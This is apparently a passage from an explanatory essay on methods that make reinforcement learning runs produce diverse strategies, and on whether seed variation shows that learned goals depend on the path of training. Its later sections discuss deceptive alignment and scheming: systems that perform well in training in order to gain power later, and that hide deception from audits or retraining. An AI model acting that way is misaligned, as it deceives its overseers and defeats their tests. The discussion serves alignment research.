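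The objection is more serious when agents differ in their goals. The door-seeking and corner-seeking agents can take the same route in training, and then they fall in the same cell and MAP-Elites keeps only one. To keep both, the user would need a measure that separates them, such as where each agent goes when the door has moved. But someone who thinks of that measure already suspects that the agents might have different goals.

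Several methods try to avoid hand-made measures. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) review some of them in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. DvD trains a population of agents to have different policies. DIAYN ignores the task's reward and trains an agent to develop many different skills. Zhou and colleagues argue that ignoring the reward makes useful strategies much harder to discover.

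An automatic measure can also count differences that hardly matter. An open 11-by-11 grid has 184,756 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, each 20 steps long. A person would probably call most of them the same strategy.

### Rewarding each run for being new

Zhou and colleagues' own method trains agents one after another and makes each new agent differ from the earlier ones. After an episode, the program calculates how unlikely the new agent's moves would have been under each earlier policy πⱼ:

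Nⱼ = −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

If Nⱼ is at least a threshold δ for every earlier policy, the agent learns from the task's reward as usual. Otherwise, for that episode, it learns only from a bonus for acting differently from the policies it resembled too closely.

Suppose the first maze agent follows the left wall and gives each move on its route a probability of 90 per cent, with the rest shared equally among the other three moves. If a second agent takes the same route, N is 20 × 0.105, or about 2.1. If it takes the bottom route, the first move adds 3.4. The first agent gives all four moves equal probability in the cells after that, so each of the other 19 moves adds 1.4, for a total of about 30. If δ is 10, the second agent can earn the task reward on the bottom route but not along the left wall.

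However, it could also follow the left wall and bump into it three times. Each bump adds 3.4, bringing N to about 12, which is enough for the episode to count as new. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a policy that barely meets the threshold and is not a natural solution to the task, but they say a well-chosen threshold often avoids this. In the maze, a threshold of 20 would rule out the three bumps but still allow the bottom route.

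A simpler method would add the novelty bonus to the task's reward in every episode. Zhou and colleagues avoid this because the agent might sacrifice task reward for novelty even after it has found a new strategy. In their method, the bonus disappears once the agent's episodes are different enough.

On a hard map in the strategy game StarCraft II, the method found six visibly different winning strategies in six runs. If the six were equally likely, finding them all by rerunning training with new seeds would take 14.7 runs on average. The researchers also report the first optimal policy learned without specialist knowledge in a set of stag-hunt games, where players earn the most by cooperating but risk a loss if their partner doesn't.

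An optional second bonus comes closer to a search for different goals. After each run, the program trains a network to predict the rewards the finished agent received. The next agent gets a bonus wherever those predictions are wrong, which draws it towards kinds of reward the earlier agent seldom collected. This could separate agents that collect different rewarded objects, but it would not help with the door and the corner, because both agents earn the same reward in the same place.

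### A team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero as a team of players that win in different ways. All the players share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. One player learns only from game results. The others also get a bonus for reaching different positions from those of their most similar teammate:

bonus = (1 − (D/ℓ₀)³) × φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

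Here φ describes where the pieces stand in the current position, ψᵢ is the average of φ over the player's games, and ψⱼ is the same average for the most similar teammate. D is the distance between the two averages. While D is below the target ℓ₀, the player gets a larger reward for positions typical of its own games but not of its teammate's. The bonus is zero when D equals ℓ₀ and changes sign beyond it, which keeps the players from becoming so different that they win less.

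The trained players differed in which side they castled on, how they arranged their pawns, and which moves they preferred in common openings. The best player was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. Choosing among the players according to the opening raised the lead to 50 points, which corresponds to scoring about 57 per cent against AlphaZero.

The team also solved more puzzles than AlphaZero on five hard sets. One measure counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer, which favours a team because it gets several attempts. This method also can't be used to choose moves in a game, because picking the right player requires knowing the answer. But the player trained only to win also solved more puzzles than AlphaZero on its own, and Zahavy and colleagues developed practical ways to choose among the players' moves.

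Both programs solved more puzzles when trained with several seeds, so ordinary reseeding provides some of the same benefit. This is consistent with the four AlphaZero runs that split evenly between two replies to the Ruy Lopez. More diverse teams also solved more puzzles.

The bonus measures only where the pieces stand and whether a player can still castle. All the players still learn to win, so "different styles" describes them better than "different goals". Their differences on unusual puzzles do suggest different blind spots.

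### Ridge Rider

Ridge Rider (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) searches the space of network weights and needs no measure of behaviour. It starts from a point where training could go in several directions and follows each in turn.

Take a network with only two weights, x and y, and suppose that training has to minimise

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²

The slope is x³ − x in the x direction and y³ − 2y in the y direction. Both are zero at the origin, so ordinary gradient descent would stay there. To find a way down, Ridge Rider uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the surface curves. Its eigenvectors are the main directions of curvature, and the matching eigenvalues give the curvature in those directions. A negative eigenvalue means that the surface bends downwards. Here the eigenvectors are simply the x and y directions, with eigenvalues 3x² −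 1 and 3y² − 2:

| Flat point | Curvature in x | Curvature in y | What Ridge Rider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −2 | branches along x and along y |
| (±1, 0) | 2 | −2 | branches along y |
| (0, ±√2) | −1 | 4 | branches along x |
| (±1, ±√2) | 2 | 4 | stops at a minimum |

Following x from the origin in both directions leads to saddle points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Following y both ways from each of them leads to all four minima, at (±1, ±√2), where f is −1.25. Starting with y instead leads to the same four. (The origin itself is strictly a maximum, since f falls in every direction, but the method works the same way there.)

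Gradient descent from a random point near the origin ends at the minimum in the same quadrant. Each run is equally likely to reach any of the four minima, so finding all four takes 8.3 runs on average. Ridge Rider reaches all four with six rides, two along x and four along y.

On less regular surfaces, random restarts can miss solutions because gradient descent favours the direction with the most negative curvature. With a step size of 0.1, each step near the origin multiplies x by 1.1 and y by 1.2, so the ratio of y to x grows nearly sixfold after 20 steps. This is harmless in this example, where x and y don't affect each other, but on other surfaces it can lead nearly every run to the same few solutions. The main directions also usually turn as the weights change, so Ridge Rider recalculates them after each step and follows the one closest to its previous direction.

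### Trees and levers

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on small decision trees. The agent goes left or right at each fork and receives 10 or −1 at the end of its path. Its policy is a table, and the researchers calculated the expected reward exactly instead of sampling episodes. They generated 20 trees at each of four sizes and gave every method the same number of steps. Ridge Rider often found over 90 per cent of the rewarding endpoints, whereas gradient descent found at most 50 per cent, whether it started from random policies or from the same starting point as Ridge Rider. The comparison favours Ridge Rider somewhat, because a step that uses the Hessian takes more computation than an ordinary one.

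They also used a harder version of Hu and colleagues' game, in which two strangers must choose the same lever to get a reward. Seven levers give a reward of 1, two give 0.8 and one gives 0.6. Strangers who pick at random among the seven best levers average 1/7, or about 0.14. They average 0.4 if they pick at random between the two middle levers, and get 0.6 if they both choose the single 0.6 lever.

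Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries to find the unique lever, but Ridge Rider doesn't. Interchangeable levers have equal eigenvalues, so their order varies between runs, while the unique lever keeps the same place. The strangers can agree beforehand to try the directions in order of eigenvalue and keep the one that produces the best cooperation between separate runs. In the experiment, this led them to the lever with a reward of 0.6.

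The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so for large networks researchers have to estimate a few eigenvectors without computing the full matrix. Parker-Holder and colleagues did this for a small network that classified handwritten digits with about 98 per cent accuracy, but their reinforcement learning tests used only tabular policies. When they estimated the Hessian from sampled episodes, the method still found more solutions than an ordinary learning program, most clearly on the smaller trees. They acknowledge that larger problems would require better ways to handle noise, and Zhou and colleagues warn that Hessian estimates can be extremely inaccurate in complex tasks.

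### Branching in games

Ridge Rider assumes a single objective. In a game, each player has its own objective, and one player's improvement can undo the other's, so their policies may cycle instead of converging. Training paths can then separate at points other than saddle points.

In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2022) look for these places by measuring how quickly nearby training paths move apart. If the gap between two paths is proportional to e^(λt) after t updates, λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In the two-weight example with a step size of 0.1, a gap in y grows by a factor of 1.2 per step near the origin, so λ is log 1.2, or about 0.18. Near a minimum, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step, and λ is about −0.51. The method adjusts the starting point to make the exponent large, then branches in the directions along which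 paths separate fastest.

The researchers tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The average loss is 1 per round if both players always cooperate and 2 if both always defect.

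| Method | Range of player 1's loss |
|---|---|
| Branching from a tuned start, ordinary gradients | 1.000 to 2.000 |
| Branching from a tuned start, LOLA | 1.000 to 2.000 |
| 20 random starts, ordinary gradients | 1.997 to 1.998 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 to 1.396 |

LOLA is a learning rule that accounts for how the opponent will learn. With ordinary gradients, all 20 random starts led to defection. This would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening if more than 14 per cent of starts led to cooperation. Branching found both cooperation and defection under either rule, with at most 20 branches. A researcher could also have found both by trying random starts with each rule, so changing the learning rule can sometimes reveal a strategy that changing the seed does not.

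Players in this game always minimise their own loss. A player that cooperates has found a different strategy for doing so, and its cooperation is not evidence that it aims to help its opponent.

### Searching for different goals

Among these studies, an image classification experiment by Parker-Holder and colleagues comes closest to a search for different goals. A classifier had to sort coloured digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in another, so it predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. In the test set, colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

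An ordinary classifier scored 87 per cent in training and 18 per cent in the test, because it had learned to use colour. A version of Ridge Rider that followed only directions shared by both training sets scored 65.5 per cent in training and 58.4 per cent in the test. The best possible score was 75 per cent in both. A method designed for this kind of problem scored higher than Ridge Rider in the test, at 65.7 per cent. So a search can find a solution that ordinary training misses, even when that solution scores lower in training. But this search needed two training sets in which colour was reliable to different degrees, and the training data from a maze where the door is always in the corner contain no such difference.

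MAP-Elites could search for agents with different goals if its behaviour measures came from test mazes instead of training mazes. For example, it could score agents on ordinary mazes and assign them to cells by how often they go to the door after it has moved. It would then keep the best door-seeker and the best corner-seeker, even if their training scores were equal.

Such a search would cover only the differences that someone had thought to test, and adding tests quickly makes the grid too large. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested their 512 agents on 11 pairs of objects. A grid that recorded only which object in each pair an agent preferred, if either, would have 3¹¹ = 177,147 cells. Testing one agent on all the pairs took 11,000 mazes, so testing just one agent per cell would take nearly two billion.

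## Does seed variation show that learned goals depend on the path of training?

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, disagree about how far a system's goals depend on the particular course of its training. Much of the dispute concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training only because good behaviour helps it reach some other goal later. Such a system can earn the same reward as one with the intended goal, so the reward can't determine which of the two a training run produces. Variation between seeds is part of the evidence about what determines the outcome.

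### High and low path dependence

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes of path dependence. When path dependence is high, predicting how a run ends requires knowing which abilities and goals form first. When it is low, every run converges on roughly the same solution, the simplest one that fits the training data.

As evidence for high path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that were trained further on the same data and sometimes generalized very differently, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail under identical settings. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic does badly for a very long time and then converges on an exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that ordinary training produces a given network with similar probability to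 drawing random weights repeatedly until a network fits the data.

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected deceptive alignment whether path dependence is very high or very low. If the path matters, he thinks a system will first pick up rough goals that correlate with reward, and later learn how its training works. Making one of those goals long-term is then a small change that raises reward at once, because it gives the system a reason to do whatever training rewards. If the path doesn't matter, simplicity favours deception, because almost any simple long-term goal leads to it, whereas the intended goal may take a lot of information to specify. A deceptive system has to reason more before each decision, but he doubts that the extra reasoning is enough to prevent deception.

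Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is less pessimistic. He estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed system, somewhat more capable than a human and aware that it is in training, would perform well largely as a strategy for gaining power later. He guesses that the path of training matters, and that this makes such a strategy more likely. He expects the extra reasoning that deception requires to count against deceptive systems in a direct comparison, so the most likely way to get one is for training to arrive at a suitable goal early and then fail to move away from it.

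Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks developers could make use of the persistence of early goals. In his main example, they first reward an AI for reaching diamonds, then train it on mazes, chess and other tasks that each end with a diamond and a reward. The tendency to seek diamonds is active whenever a reward arrives, so each new task should strengthen it. Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objects that the agent would also have many other learned tendencies, and sees no argument that reflecting on them would lead it to settle on diamonds. Turner concedes that the diamond goal may fail to form properly, but regards this as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

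Turner's plan can work only if the learned values depend on the path of training and mostly not on the seed. Developers could not rely on a schedule of rewards unless it produced the same values in nearly every run.

### The argument from seeds

Someone who thinks that goals are largely a matter of luck could argue from seeds like this:

1. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different agents.
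2. Some of these agents have different goals.
3. Developers train larger systems in similar ways.
4. Therefore the goals of larger systems are partly accidental.

Much of the usual evidence shows only that the agents differ, not that their goals do. Hubinger's reinforcement learning example compares runs that learned the task with runs that learned almost nothing. A simulated walker that never learns to walk hasn't acquired a different goal, and a Minecraft agent that finds its first diamond 50 million steps later than another may have the same goal. The BERT result is more relevant, because those networks were trained on the same data and differed on new data, but BERT processes text and doesn't act in an environment.

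The maze agents chose different objects when only the seed changed, which is direct evidence that they had learned different goals. But toy tasks may leave an agent's goal less determined than rich ones do. Suppose that 1,000 wrong goals fit an agent's first task perfectly, and that each further kind of task has a 10 per cent chance of exposing each wrong goal. After 50 further kinds of task, about five wrong goals would still fit. After 100, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that any wrong goal still fit.

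Deceptive alignment is an exception to this calculation, because adding tasks never exposes a system that does whatever training rewards. Hubinger grants that developers can fix CoinRun by moving the coin, and assumes that training includes every counterexample of this kind. Even then, a system with some other long-term goal could earn full reward by acting as if it had the intended one. Carlsmith adds that a very wide variety of goals would give a system a motive to do this, if performing well in training is a good way to gain power. Richer training might therefore remove mistakes like heading for the corner without determining the system's long-term goal. The maze agents provide no evidence about this possibility, since they have no information about their own training.

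How closely the training of larger systems resembles that of game-playing agents depends on the stage. In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which Hubinger wrote with Vivek Hebbar, one reader expects the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from a model's influence on its own training data, which occurs in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary text prediction. If so, evidence from game-playing agents should apply best to the reinforcement learning stage of a language model's training. The experiments in which language-model runs often reached similar scores reseeded only that stage and kept the same pretrained network, so they can't show which tendencies another pretraining run would have produced.

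The word "partly" in the conclusion also covers a wide range. If half of all runs acquire a different goal, a developer can expect to see both goals within a few runs. If only one run in 500 does, the conclusion is still true, but the developer will probably never see the exception.

### Chance without a path

Even if seeds did change the goals of large systems, it would not follow that the order of events in training matters. Carlsmith separates three questions that discussions of path dependence tend to run together:

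- whether new starting weights would change the result
- whether a slightly different version of the training process would change it
- whether the result depends on the fact that training has to build the network step by step

Changing the starting weights can show that the learned goal depends on them, but not that it depends on the path of training. Suppose a developer draws complete sets of random weights, as in the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, until one scores well in the maze. If 70 per cent of the well-scoring networks head for the door and 30 per cent for the corner, then 30 per cent of seeds will produce a corner-seeker. Chance determines the goal, but there is no path of training because the developer drew the weights all at once. Carlsmith therefore regards differences between seeds as compatible with the results that Hubinger treats as typical of low path dependence.

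He makes the converse point about grokking. A network might converge on the same algorithm in every run because training can only assemble the algorithm's parts in a certain order. He compares this to evolution, which has apparently had great difficulty producing wheels. If that is because a half-built wheel is useless, rerunning evolution would give the same result each time, even though the result depends on evolution having to proceed in steps.

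The disagreement is partly about how to define path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger count variance across runs as a form of it, so any effect of the seed qualifies under their definition. But a developer who wants to change a system's goal also needs to know whether the order of training matters, and seed variation alone is no reason to expect that reordering the tasks would help.

Reinforcement learning offers clearer evidence that the path can matter. In Chung and colleagues' bandit, every run starts from the same policy, so starting weights can't explain why runs settle on different arms. In nearly every run, the first few draws determine which arm the policy settles on. The random-sampling picture also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because it assumes the network fits a fixed set of data, while an agent's data depend on what its earlier policies did. But settling on a worse arm is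 a difference in behaviour and score, which again doesn't establish a difference in goal.

### Agreement without independence

Conversely, one could argue that if every seed leads to the same goal, the goal doesn't depend on the path. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post takes roughly this view and expects basically no path dependence in most current architectures, because results replicate so well.

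Another commenter replies with the example of a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. Ordinary training gives one boundary. Training for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, then removing the penalty, gives another boundary, which persists for at least 5,000 more steps. So nearly all random starts could lead to the same result while a simple change early in training leads to a different one. The first commenter accepts that such changes probably exist but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path hardly matters when developers train as usual.

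A new seed leaves a large part of the path unchanged. It can alter the starting weights, the sampled actions and the order of data within a stage, but the sequence of stages and the rewards stay as the developer set them. Brown and Young's model of maze agents allows an exact calculation of how this could hide an effect. Each stage of training moves the model's adjustable numbers, w, in a straight line until the goal's value reaches 1/τ:

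w_new = w + (1/τ − g·w) × g / |g|²

Here g is a list of numbers that describes the goal's colour and shape, weighted by how strongly the agent responds to each, and g·w is the goal's current value. Suppose an agent trains on goal a and then on goal b, starting from zero. If both lists have length 1 and their overlap is ρ = a·b, the result is

w = (1/τ) × [a + (1 − ρ)b]

Reversing the order swaps a and b, and the two results differ by ρ(a − b)/τ. The order therefore makes no difference if the goals share nothing (ρ = 0) or are identical (a = b), but it matters if they partly overlap.

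ρ is 0.5 when each goal has two equally strong features and the goals share one, as the red diamond and the red cross do. The agent then chooses whichever goal it trained on first in about 59 per cent of tests. This simplified model contains no randomness, so every run would give exactly the same result, but reversing the training stages would still reverse the preference.

Brown and Young conclude that the values of reinforcement learning agents are path dependent. They used one seed per agent, so their evidence concerns the training sequence rather than the effect of the seed. The order of training explained little of the overall variation. They also found that a model fitted only to agents trained on one goal could predict the preferences of agents trained on two. This gives some support to Turner's hope that developers can predict how a sequence of rewards shapes values, although these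 agents chose between coloured shapes in a maze.

The answer can also depend on whether one compares networks' internals or their behaviour. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) describes networks that learned the same three tasks in two ways, by grokking and by steady improvement. The tasks were recognising the phases of a simple physical model, modular arithmetic and reading handwritten digits, none of which involves an agent with a goal. If the title is accurate and the networks learn the same features but encode them differently, the path affects their internals but perhaps not their behaviour.

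### Audits and retraining

An audit here means a thorough test of one finished system's goals. What it tells a developer about the next system depends on what determines the goal:

| What determines the goal | Does an audit of one run apply to a retrained system? | Can a new seed remove a bad goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The data and rewards, in any order | Yes, if these stay the same | No |
| The order of training | Only if the order stays the same | No, but a new order might |
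| The seed | No, each run needs its own audit | Sometimes |

Suppose a developer starts by treating every possible share of runs that end with a bad goal, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. If an audit of one run finds a good goal, the chance that the next run also has one is two in three. If audits of 20 runs all find good goals, the chance is 21 in 22, or about 95 per cent. If the seed made no difference, one accurate audit would show whether every repeat of the same training ends with a good goal.

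Hebbar and Hubinger note that small differences in training procedure between laboratories should also matter little if path dependence is low. If it is high, laboratories might have to copy a safe training procedure very precisely.

Developers who catch a system deceiving them can train it further or start again from new weights. Hubinger warns that further training may make the system either less deceptive or better at hiding its deception. He expects it to get better at hiding, because making a system more cautious is a smaller change than replacing its goal. Starting again avoids inheriting the old goal, but it only helps if the new run can turn out differently and the developer can recognise a bad goal. A developer who keeps restarting until a system passes the test may end up with one whose bad goal the test misses.

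If path dependence is high, developers could also inspect the system partway through training and correct its goals before it understands enough to deceive them. Hebbar and Hubinger expect early findings to stay valid in that case, but if path dependence is low, a late reorganization of the network could invalidate them. Developers can't infer from differences between seeds whether early findings will stay valid, because two runs might diverge early or late in training.

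### Estimating a rate from small runs

If goals do vary by chance, developers could train many small systems and count how often a bad goal appears. Zero cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. The calculation used for the three hide-and-seek runs gives the highest rate p that zero cases in n independent runs still allow at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 runs has a bad goal, the true rate of bad goals could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If one of the 20 has a bad goal, the rate could be as high as about 22 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a bad goal, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

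These limits assume that the test catches every bad goal. If it misses half of them, zero cases in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 28 per cent. The limits also assume that the runs are independent samples of the process being studied. Twenty reinforcement learning runs from one pretrained network can only estimate the rate for that network. Runs can also share a fault for reasons unrelated to the seed, as the Go engines did, so a low rate of disagreement is not evidence that bad goals are rare.

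Runs of small systems are least informative about deceptive alignment. Carlsmith treats an understanding of the training process as a precondition for it. Systems too small to have that understanding would produce no cases in any number of runs, even if deceptive alignment were common in larger systems.
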